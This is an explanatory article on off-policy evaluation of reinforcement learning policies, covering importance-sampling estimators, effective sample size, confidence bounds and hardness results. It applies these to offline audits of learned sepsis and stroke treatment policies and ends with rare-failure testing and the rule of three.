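An unbiased estimate can still be useless if too few logged runs match the target policy. Suppose the target policy is deterministic, always taking one particular action in each state, and the logging policy takes that action with probability 0.6 at every step. A run of $H$ steps has a non-zero weight only if it matches the target policy throughout, which happens with probability $0.6^H$. Of 10,000 runs, about 60 match over 10 steps, and each has a weight of $1/0.6^{10}\approx165$. Over 20 steps, the expected number of matches is 0.37.

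With 20 steps, there is a 69% chance that no run matches, which makes the estimate 0. Each matching run has a weight of about 27,000. If every run earned a reward of exactly 1, any estimate other than 0 would be at least 2.7. The estimate would be correct on average but never close to the true value of 1.

The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

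If $k$ runs share the same weight and all the others have a weight of zero, the ESS is $k$. If nine runs have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth has a weight of 9.1, the ESS is 1.2. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with older samples, explains that this variance is roughly the variance of a single outcome, divided by the ESS, if outcomes and weights are only weakly related.

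Chen and colleagues show that if the ratios at successive steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight is the one-step value raised to the power $H$, which is why long horizons do so much damage. The one-step value in the example is $1/0.6\approx1.67$. Even a much smaller mismatch compounds in a language model that treats each token as an action. At 1.05 per token, a 200-token reply has an average squared weight of about 17,000, so 10,000 logged replies would have an ESS below one. The same problem occurs in medicine, where *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an ESS of 1.9 out of 500 patients.

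One remedy is to evaluate a policy closer to the logger. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that give several actions some probability, which might also suit doctors who want to choose among suggestions. Suppose the target policy in the 20-step example took its preferred action 80% of the time and otherwise chose among the other actions as the logger does. The 10,000 runs would then have an ESS of about 460. At 70%, the ESS would be about 4,400. But these figures are for different, more cautious policies, so an auditor can't present them as evidence about the original one.

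The ESS can also be high when the target policy often takes an action that the logger never took. Suppose that, in a one-step problem, the target policy takes such an action half the time and otherwise copies the logger. Every recorded run then has a weight of 0.5, so the ESS equals the number of records, even though they contain no examples of the new action. The average weight reveals the gap because it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

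### Getting more from the same weights

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of observed results, which rules out absurd values such as 2.7, but it is now biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the logged result, whatever the target policy is. The bias shrinks as records accumulate.

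*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that an action can't affect rewards that have already arrived. It multiplies the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}{\mu(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}\right)r_t^i.$$

The estimate is still unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1. In the example, about 780 of the 10,000 runs match for the first five steps, so they contribute to the estimate of the fifth reward. The method helps little if the only reward comes at the end, as when the outcome is survival.

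Some evaluators limit the weights instead. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one-step ratios, clipped between 0.1 and 10, because its logged sequences of 256 puzzles are far too long for full weights. This makes the estimate stable but changes what it measures, because one-step ratios correct for the choice of the current puzzle but not for how earlier choices would have changed the player.

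### Predicting instead of reweighting

The auditor can instead make a *model-based* estimate by using the records to fit the domain's transition probabilities and rewards, then running the target policy in the resulting simulator. The simulation can combine the beginning of one recorded run with the end of another. If all runs in the 20-step example kept passing through the same few states, about 6,000 of the 10,000 would be informative about each decision, although almost none match the target policy at every step.

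*Fitted Q-evaluation* skips the simulator and predicts long-run value directly. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. For a fixed horizon, the auditor works backwards. At the last step, a regression predicts the reward from the state and action. At each earlier step, the regression predicts

$$r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a'),$$

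the reward just received plus the predicted value of continuing with the target policy. The average prediction over starting states is the estimate.

These methods have low variance, but they are biased if the regression can't represent the true values. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this bias is generally hard to determine from the data. Fitted Q-evaluation trains each regression on the output of another, so it can be unstable even when the regression can represent the final answer, as van der Laan and Kallus (2026) explain in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*. Standard guarantees also require *Bellman completeness*, which means that applying the formula above to any function the regression can represent must give another function it can represent.

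Their alternative weights individual state-action pairs instead of whole runs. Each weight is how often the target policy would encounter the pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. This avoids the long product but requires estimating the ratio. The fitted model must be able to represent the true ratio, and the data must cover every pair the target policy would reach. All these shortcuts also assume that the recorded state captures everything relevant about the past. If the state omits something that matters, such as how long a patient has been deteriorating, joining parts of different runs can produce a history that would never occur.

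### Correcting predictions with weights

*Doubly robust* estimators use weighted records to correct a prediction. Jiang and Li define the estimate for each run backwards, starting from zero after the last step:

$$\hat V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\left(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the state under the target policy, and the bracketed term is the prediction's error. Suppose a model predicts 70% survival in a one-step problem, and survival in the weighted records is 6 percentage points lower. The corrected estimate is 64%. The weights multiply only the error, so a good prediction keeps the variance low.

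If the logging probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased even when the prediction is poor, as long as the prediction and the target policy come from data not used for the estimate. If the logging probabilities are themselves estimated, the estimate approaches the right answer as the sample grows when either they or the prediction are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. This guarantee fails if both are wrong, which could easily happen when an unrecorded factor distorts both. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, add that these estimators still depend on the effective sample size. After 15 steps of the earlier example, about five of the 10,000 runs still match the target policy, which leaves almost no data to correct the predictions for later steps.

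Jiang and Li tested their estimator on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 5,000 runs of 100 steps, it was more accurate than ordinary or weighted importance sampling for all four target policies. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did equally well for two of the four. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced another hybrid, MAGIC, which uses weights for the early part of a run and predictions for the rest. It chooses how to combine estimates that switch at different points.

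*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, where running the target policy 10,000 times gave its true value. No method was consistently best. The table gives the conditions that suited four of them, and how often each came within 10% of the best performer.

| Estimator | Conditions that suit it | Near the top |
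|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weighted importance sampling | Short horizon, similar policies | 4.7% |
| Weights for states instead of runs | Long horizon, similar policies | 19.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Random environment, very different policies | 23.7% |
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | Prediction model badly wrong | 30.0% |

The most reliable of these methods was near the top in fewer than a third of the tests. An auditor with real records usually has no true answer to compare the estimates with, and may not know which row applies.

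### Lower bounds

Before approving a policy, an auditor may care less about the best estimate of its value than about a value it will almost certainly reach. A *high-confidence lower bound* at level $\delta$ exceeds the true value with probability at most $\delta$. An organisation can keep its current policy unless the new policy's lower bound is higher than the current policy's value.

Take the 10-step example, with 10,000 runs and 60 matches, and suppose the outcome is survival and the estimate is 80%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound from the largest possible weighted result $b$ alone, by subtracting $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. Since $b\approx165$, the margin at $\delta=0.05$ is about 2.0, on a scale where survival runs from 0 to 1. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) instead uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin depends mainly on the measured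 variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the weighted results:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This gives a margin of 0.45, so the auditor could claim survival of at least 35%. If the auditor assumes the average follows a normal distribution, the bound rises to about 61%, or 72% with weighted importance sampling. All three bounds come from the same records, but the two higher ones depend on approximations that may fail.

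Another approximate method is the *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the runs. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), it can need about a tenth as much data as strict inequalities. But neither the bootstrap nor the normal approximation can detect rare, large weights that are missing from the sample. In the 20-step example there will probably be no matches, so every weighted result and the measured variance will be zero. Both methods then give an interval from 0 to 0, which would appear to prove that the new policy causes no injuries if the outcome were the number of injuries.

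Better bounds need extra assumptions or a narrower problem. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) obtained tighter bounds from weighted importance sampling, but only for single decisions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) reports the lowest and highest values among the value functions in a chosen class that fit the records. For data with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus count only rewards collected before the target policy first does something the data do not cover. If rewards are never negative, this gives a cautious underestimate of the policy's value.

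### Allowing for hidden confounders

The bounds so far allow for chance but not for missing variables. A *sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced the logger's choices and finds the best and worst results consistent with that limit. The limit is often a number $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which these unrecorded factors could multiply or divide the odds of an action.

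In the hospital example, the odds of treatment looked even, but they were actually 4 to 1 for the severely ill and 1 to 4 for the others, so $\Gamma=4$. No patient had more than an 80% chance of treatment, so each treated patient represents at least $1/0.8=1.25$ patients. Treated survivors make up 29% of all patients, so if doctors treated everyone, at least $29\%\times1.25\approx36\%$ would survive. Treated patients who died make up 21%, so at least 26% would die. Survival therefore lies between 36% and 74%, which includes the true 70%. The same calculation for treating no one gives a survival range of 45% to 82.5%.

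The ranges overlap, so the records don't show which policy is better. An auditor can also work out how small $\Gamma$ must be for the original ranking to hold. Here the ranges meet at $\Gamma=1.5$, where hidden factors could shift a 50% chance of treatment to as low as 40% or as high as 60%. Doctors can discuss whether a shift of that size is plausible more easily than whether the records are complete.

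Small errors multiply over many decisions, so a 20% error in each ratio becomes a factor of 6 after ten steps. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, obtained useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision in each run. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, treat processes without a fixed end. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) covers factors that change independently at each step, and finds that existing methods give extremely wide bounds when the factors persist. Hidden factors often persist in medicine, since a frail patient usually stays frail.

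### When no estimator can succeed

It is natural to hope that a cleverer estimator would escape the exponential loss of evidence. Jiang and Li proved that in the most general case none can. When the whole history may matter and the only reward comes at the end, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one run is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(V(s_t)\right)\right],$$

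where $w_{1:t-1}$ is the weight of the run up to the previous step and $\operatorname{Var}_t$ is the variance given the history so far. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if its predictions are perfect. The squared weights remain because they come from the problem itself.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, showed that knowing the target policy's long-run value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features isn't enough either. An adviser who knows the set of possible worlds, but not which one is real, chooses the queries in advance. Each query gives the evaluator the exact reward and transition probabilities for one state and action. Even so, for some problems with no fixed end, evaluation needs roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ queries, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 11 features, Zanette's exact formula gives about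 1.3 billion queries to estimate a value between −1 and 1 to within 1 more than half the time.

Evaluation is difficult because each record shows only a reward, which equals the difference between the long-run value of a state and the discounted value of what follows. In feature space, the record gives information about the direction $\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a')$, where $\phi$ is the list of features. The following state can exactly cancel the direction the evaluator wanted to learn about. To supply the missing information, the data must include a point in one small region out of exponentially many. For the related task of finding the best policy, Zanette proved that a learner that can react to what it observes needs to try only $d+1$ policies in one of these hard problems. The theorem concerns worst cases, and Zanette lists easier ones, including problems with a small set of states and actions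 that the data cover completely, and linear problems with a fixed horizon and exact feedback.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves an exponential bound that holds even with a fixed horizon. In the proof, an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or lower corridor. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. Two candidate worlds differ only in where the agent goes if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the world.

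The logger picks each action with probability 1/3 at first. Afterwards it tends to repeat itself: it continues with probability 2/3 if it has never used a gate, and otherwise favours the gate it used last. Any gate erases the effect of the first step, so a run is informative only if it never uses one, which has probability

$$p_H=\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

To estimate the target policy's value to within 1/8, with probability of failure at most $\delta$, any method needs at least

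$$n\ge\frac{2\,\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)}{p_H\ln3}$$

runs. Here $\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)=(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$ measures how hard it is to tell two hypotheses apart with that reliability. At $\delta=0.05$ it is 2.65, and the bound is about 21,400 runs for a horizon of 20 and 4.1 billion for a horizon of 50. Ten more steps multiply the requirement by 58.

The result holds even though these records would pass many checks. The logger gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. After the first step, the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time, and the rest of a run gives good evidence about which corridor it is in. There are no hidden confounders, since the logger reacts only to its own recorded actions. The evaluator also has complete descriptions of both worlds and unlimited computing power. Jajoo confirmed the main proofs with the proof checker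 Lean and simulated the best possible estimator. At a horizon of 24, the estimator needed 143,982 logged runs to be right 90% of the time, whereas seven runs of the target policy itself were enough at any horizon.

Human decision-makers often act on their memory of a case, so this kind of logging is common, though few real tasks erase information so thoroughly. Several kinds of structure rule out the worst cases. In Jajoo's example, four runs are enough if the records reveal the corridor after the first step. More generally, the data need to cover the combinations of domain state and logger memory that the target policy would meet, or the influence of the distant past has to fade. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that when the recorded state sufficiently summarizes the past, the best achievable error can grow polynomially with the horizon instead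 of exponentially. Short horizons and target policies close to the logger help in any setting.

### A procedure for an audit

An auditor can turn these results into a fixed order of work, with the thresholds chosen before anyone sees an estimate.

1. Check overlap. For each type of situation, compare the target policy's actions with how often the logger took them, and check that the average weight is close to 1. If important actions have no precedent, evaluate a policy without them or report bounds.

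2. Report the effective sample size, the largest weight and the number of runs that still match at each step. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the records. The absolute number matters too, since 10% of 200 runs is only 20. A method based on prediction does not use these weights, as Lee et al. point out, so it needs its own check of whether the data cover the situations it predicts.

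3. Compare estimators with different weaknesses, using runs that played no part in training or choosing the target policy, and give an interval for each. Disagreement is a warning. Agreement between fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate means little if the effective sample size is tiny, because both then rest on the same predictions. If an older policy has known results, check whether the method can recover them.

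4. State the assumptions that the records cannot test, in terms that people in the domain can dispute. These include the absence of hidden confounders and a domain that will respond as before. Give the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion would change.

5. Decline to give a number if the checks fail. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends intervals over single estimates when coverage is poor, and no deployment until more data are available. The auditor can specify which data would help, such as records from a logger that sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions, or a small supervised trial of the target policy.

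## Offline evaluation of treatment policies for sepsis and stroke

Hospitals keep detailed records and cannot experiment on patients with an untried policy, so off-policy evaluation suits medicine. Several studies of sepsis and stroke produced estimates that looked precise but were based on very few patients, or that changed when the researchers altered the reward.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best dose of each is uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a learned policy for choosing both doses.

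The researchers developed the policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, and every four hours the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. The only reward came at the end and was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The researchers built 500 versions, kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units.

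Weighted importance sampling gave the learned policy a value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announced plans for a trial in British hospitals.

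Converting these values back into deaths shows how strong the claim was. If a fraction $m$ of patients die, and a typical record has 14 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the value is roughly

$$V\approx 0.99^{14}\times 100\,(1-2m).$$

The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the hospitals' records. The learned policy's 84.5 corresponds to just over 1%. Better dosing might save lives, but it is hard to believe it would prevent nine in ten deaths.

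The weights are a more likely explanation. To avoid giving most records a weight of zero, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of the policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This makes every weight nonzero, but each departure from the recommended action multiplies the numerator of the weight by about 0.0004 instead of 0.99, so a record with two or three departures usually has almost no effect on the estimate.

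In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues reported that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that their policy did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, it also chose an action that doctors had taken more than 5% of the time.

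The reply explains the no-drug result but also concedes that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. The policy's average doses also don't show which patients count most in the estimate. A policy could recommend high doses for many patients and still get its score from the few mild cases in which the doctors' treatment happened to match it throughout. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most one patient in twenty had received the recommended treatment.

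Other parts of the reply are stronger. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, so they could not test whether the original study was reproducible. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated the doctors' policy in their model of the disease and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual mortality of 22.5%. This supports the model's predictions for ordinary care, but not for treatment sequences that doctors rarely used. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

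### Which patients the estimate rests on

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, studied similar policies on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm therefore had data linking aggressive treatment to poor outcomes but almost no data on minimal treatment, which it came to favour. The AI Clinician's developers had guarded against this by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

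Giving a policy too few actions to choose from caused a different error. A policy that could only choose whether to put patients on a ventilator chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could select. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

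The recommended treatments also depended largely on how patients happened to be clustered. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%, while choosing at random among 25 actions would give 4%. An auditor can detect this quickly by rerunning the training, but not from the final policy's estimated value alone.

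For a policy with 750 states, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients at every step.

With so little evidence, the choice of estimator determined how the policies ranked. Unweighted methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but it relied on a model that was too optimistic. The model predicted a value of about 70, although with a discount factor of 0.95 a typical stay is worth at most 51 even if every patient survives. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which needs no model, removed the learned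 policy's advantage and made giving no treatment appear best. The estimates were too uncertain to establish any of these rankings.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. Plotting mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended dose gives a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the two agree. They found the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the curve for the no-treatment policy. The other policies give similar curves because most of their dose categories are close to zero on the scale of the plot.

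The choice of a four-hour step can also affect the result. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that the pattern of results depended on the learning method, with one- and two-hour steps doing best overall under one of the two methods. Shorter steps can capture rapid changes, but they make evaluation harder because each record contains more decisions. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions at four-hour intervals and 80 at one-hour intervals, and Sun and Tang had to cap the weights to compare the step sizes.

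These estimates also assume that survival is the right measure. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), the AI Clinician's lead author and others argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a life, and that data labels wrongly treat every such death as a failure. Past decisions can also shape recorded outcomes. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, the record links stopping treatment with death. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude these cases, but an auditor would still need to ask doctors and patients whether the reward reflects the care they want.

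### A stroke policy that lost its advantage

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids long products of weights, but it can fail in other ways. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, published by Kihun Rhee in August 2026, describes a policy for preventing further strokes. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, used records of 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six options, mostly combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

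The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was almost $10^{15}$. The cause was poor overlap rather than a long horizon, since there were only two decisions. Doctors discharged 59% of patients on one option and fewer than 2% on another, so the policy sometimes chose options that doctors had rarely used.

Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The main outcome was the modified Rankin Scale, which rates disability three months after a stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The estimated advantage over doctors was +0.0069 ($p=0.048$), rising to +0.0101 ($p=0.0002$) when the reward included a penalty for marked neurological deterioration within 72 hours. One point on the disability scale was worth about 0.167, so even the larger gain was only about 0.06 of a point. The small $p$-value came from 15 training runs that reused the same patients,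 so the runs are less independent than the test requires.

The reward caused a further problem. Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and information from admission predicted 70% of its variation. Severity also affects which drugs a patient receives. An estimate can therefore credit a treatment with a good result that was already likely because the stroke was mild. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. To test for it, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from admission data $x_0$ alone, and rewarded only the difference between the prediction $\hat f(x_0)$ and the actual outcome $Y$:

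$$r=-\frac{Y-\hat f(x_0)}{6}.$$

Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. If the reward were $-Y/6$, the first patient would earn −0.50 and the second −0.33. After the adjustment, the first earns +0.17 for doing better than expected, and the second earns −0.17 for doing worse.

With this adjustment, the estimated advantage was +0.0033 ($p=0.132$). With the deterioration penalty included and adjusted in the same way, it was +0.0025 ($p=0.291$). In a test with one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients, the estimated advantage likewise fell, from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

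The usual sensitivity check, the *E-value*, had not revealed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of +0.0101 was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain it away. But severity was recorded, and it distorted the estimate through the reward, a kind of distortion the E-value does not measure.

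This E-value was also a poor measure of robustness. E-values apply to risk ratios, so Rhee had to convert the policy's advantage into one by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential of the result. A tiny effect can therefore have a huge E-value if the estimate is precise enough. Treating all 15 runs as independent would have raised the E-value from 18 to 302.

The adjustment is best understood as a test of the evaluation method. Like potential-based shaping, subtracting the prediction changes every policy's value by the same amount, because $\hat f(x_0)$ is fixed before treatment starts. An exact evaluation of the same two policies would therefore give the same advantage with or without this step. A change in the estimate suggests that the regression had not fully separated severity from treatment. But the experiment can't show how much of the fall had this cause, because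 the adjusted reward also dropped special terms for death and good recovery, and each reward produced its own learned policy. When Rhee adjusted the outcome but not the deterioration penalty, the estimate fell to −0.0065, which would make the policy worse than the doctors. The estimate's sign therefore depends on how the reward is defined, which makes it a weak basis for changing treatment.

The results also don't prove that the policy had no benefit. The prediction model may attribute part of a drug's effect to the characteristics of the patients who usually receive it. Rhee estimates that the adjustment removes at most 27% of a real effect, assuming the effect is the same for everyone. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the estimated advantage from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still below the smallest advantage the study could reliably detect, about 0.006. All the patients came from one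 registry of specialist centres that already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. 98.3% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so the study barely tested treatment that adapts over time.

### Six checks and a simpler one

Rhee turned the analysis into a checklist for clinical studies.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
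| 1 | Use fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the training algorithm's own value estimates if they are at least twice as high | They were 5 to 131 times as high |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records | 0.21% |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value for hidden factors | 18.37 for the larger gain |
| 4 | Remove the patient's initial prognosis from the reward and evaluate again | The gain was no longer significant |
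| 5 | Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning | The estimated benefit of statins shrank by 75% after adjustment, and no treatment significantly reduced repeat ischaemic strokes |
| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups persist | A difference by severity remained, but one between hospitals disappeared |

The AI Clinician paper and two later clinical studies that Rhee reviewed did not report step 1 or steps 4 to 6. The checklist comes from experience with one registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere. Passing step 1 is also weak evidence, because fitted Q-evaluation produced the misleading gain.

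A simpler check is to compare the estimate for the doctors' policy with the results the doctors actually achieved. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for steroid doses on records of 3,070 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation gave it a value of 1.94, against 1.84 for the doctors, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus up to 0.15 a day for improvements, for at most seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the rewards for survival and death averaged 0.23. Even if every patient had earned the largest bonus for all seven days, the doctors' average would have been 1.28, below the estimated 1.84.

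The estimate of 1.84 therefore does not fit the published reward, and the gap of 0.10 between the policies means little until someone explains the discrepancy. The study also excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, although the learned policy withheld steroids more often than doctors did. Zhang and colleagues do describe their policy as a source of hypotheses and call for trials.

### Screening policies before a trial

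Despite these problems, Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring the records would be like telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience. Checking a policy offline puts no patient at risk, so even a rough check is worthwhile if it eliminates bad candidates. Some checks don't require an estimate of survival. For example, a doctor can reject a policy after seeing that it recommends withholding treatment from the sickest patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician.

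Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) screened a policy more carefully in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. The policy decided once a day whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid. They trained it on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. The policy left the decision to the doctors in 36 of its 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference. It recommended what most doctors already did in 22 others, and the less common choice in only two.

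This restraint gave an effective sample size of 3,168. When Lee and colleagues removed the option of deferring to doctors, no candidate policy had an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, and they rejected them all. The final policy's estimated mortality was 5.7%, compared with 6.2% for the doctors, with an interval that just included no improvement. Among the 2,152 patients who passed through one of the two unusual states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the doctors, with an effective sample size of 550. Unrecorded differences between patients could explain these gains, and Lee and colleagues call the analysis a preliminary step before prospective studies.

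Such an analysis can make a trial much smaller. A randomised trial would need about 35,000 patients in each arm to detect a fall in mortality from 6.2% to 5.7% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If it enrolled only patients like those in the two unusual states, and the estimated fall from 3.8% to 2.2% were real, it would need about 1,800 in each arm. By the same calculation, detecting a fall as large as the AI Clinician's estimate implied would take roughly 50 patients in each arm.

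None of these studies assigned patients to a learned policy, so none could test whether the policy would perform as estimated. Prospective studies of intensive-care AI are uncommon. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review in which only 18 of 494 studies were prospective, and *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, still describes prospective clinical use as relatively limited. There is little evidence on how often trials confirm gains estimated offline. Trials of algorithms that learn in use, such as the Oralytics trial on toothbrushing, do not directly provide it, because the policy keeps changing while patients use it.

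A trial would also show what doctors do with the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* examined this for the AI Clinician, using 24 patient scenarios instead of live patients. If doctors follow only the recommendations they already agree with, patients will receive much the same treatment as before, even if the learned policy has a high estimated value.

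## Looking for rare and severe failures in simulation and testing

Hospital records contain many bad outcomes, but other failures are far rarer. In the United States in 2013, one person died on the road for roughly every 92 million miles driven, so a developer's driving logs may contain no deaths. To learn about such failures, an auditor has to run the system on real roads or in a simulator, and then decide what to conclude if nothing goes wrong.

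### What a clean record proves

After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$, a result that statisticians call the *rule of three*. It follows from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\;n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, which is accurate for small $p$. To show that a failure is rarer than one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. A much shorter test proves little, since a system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 trials in a row.

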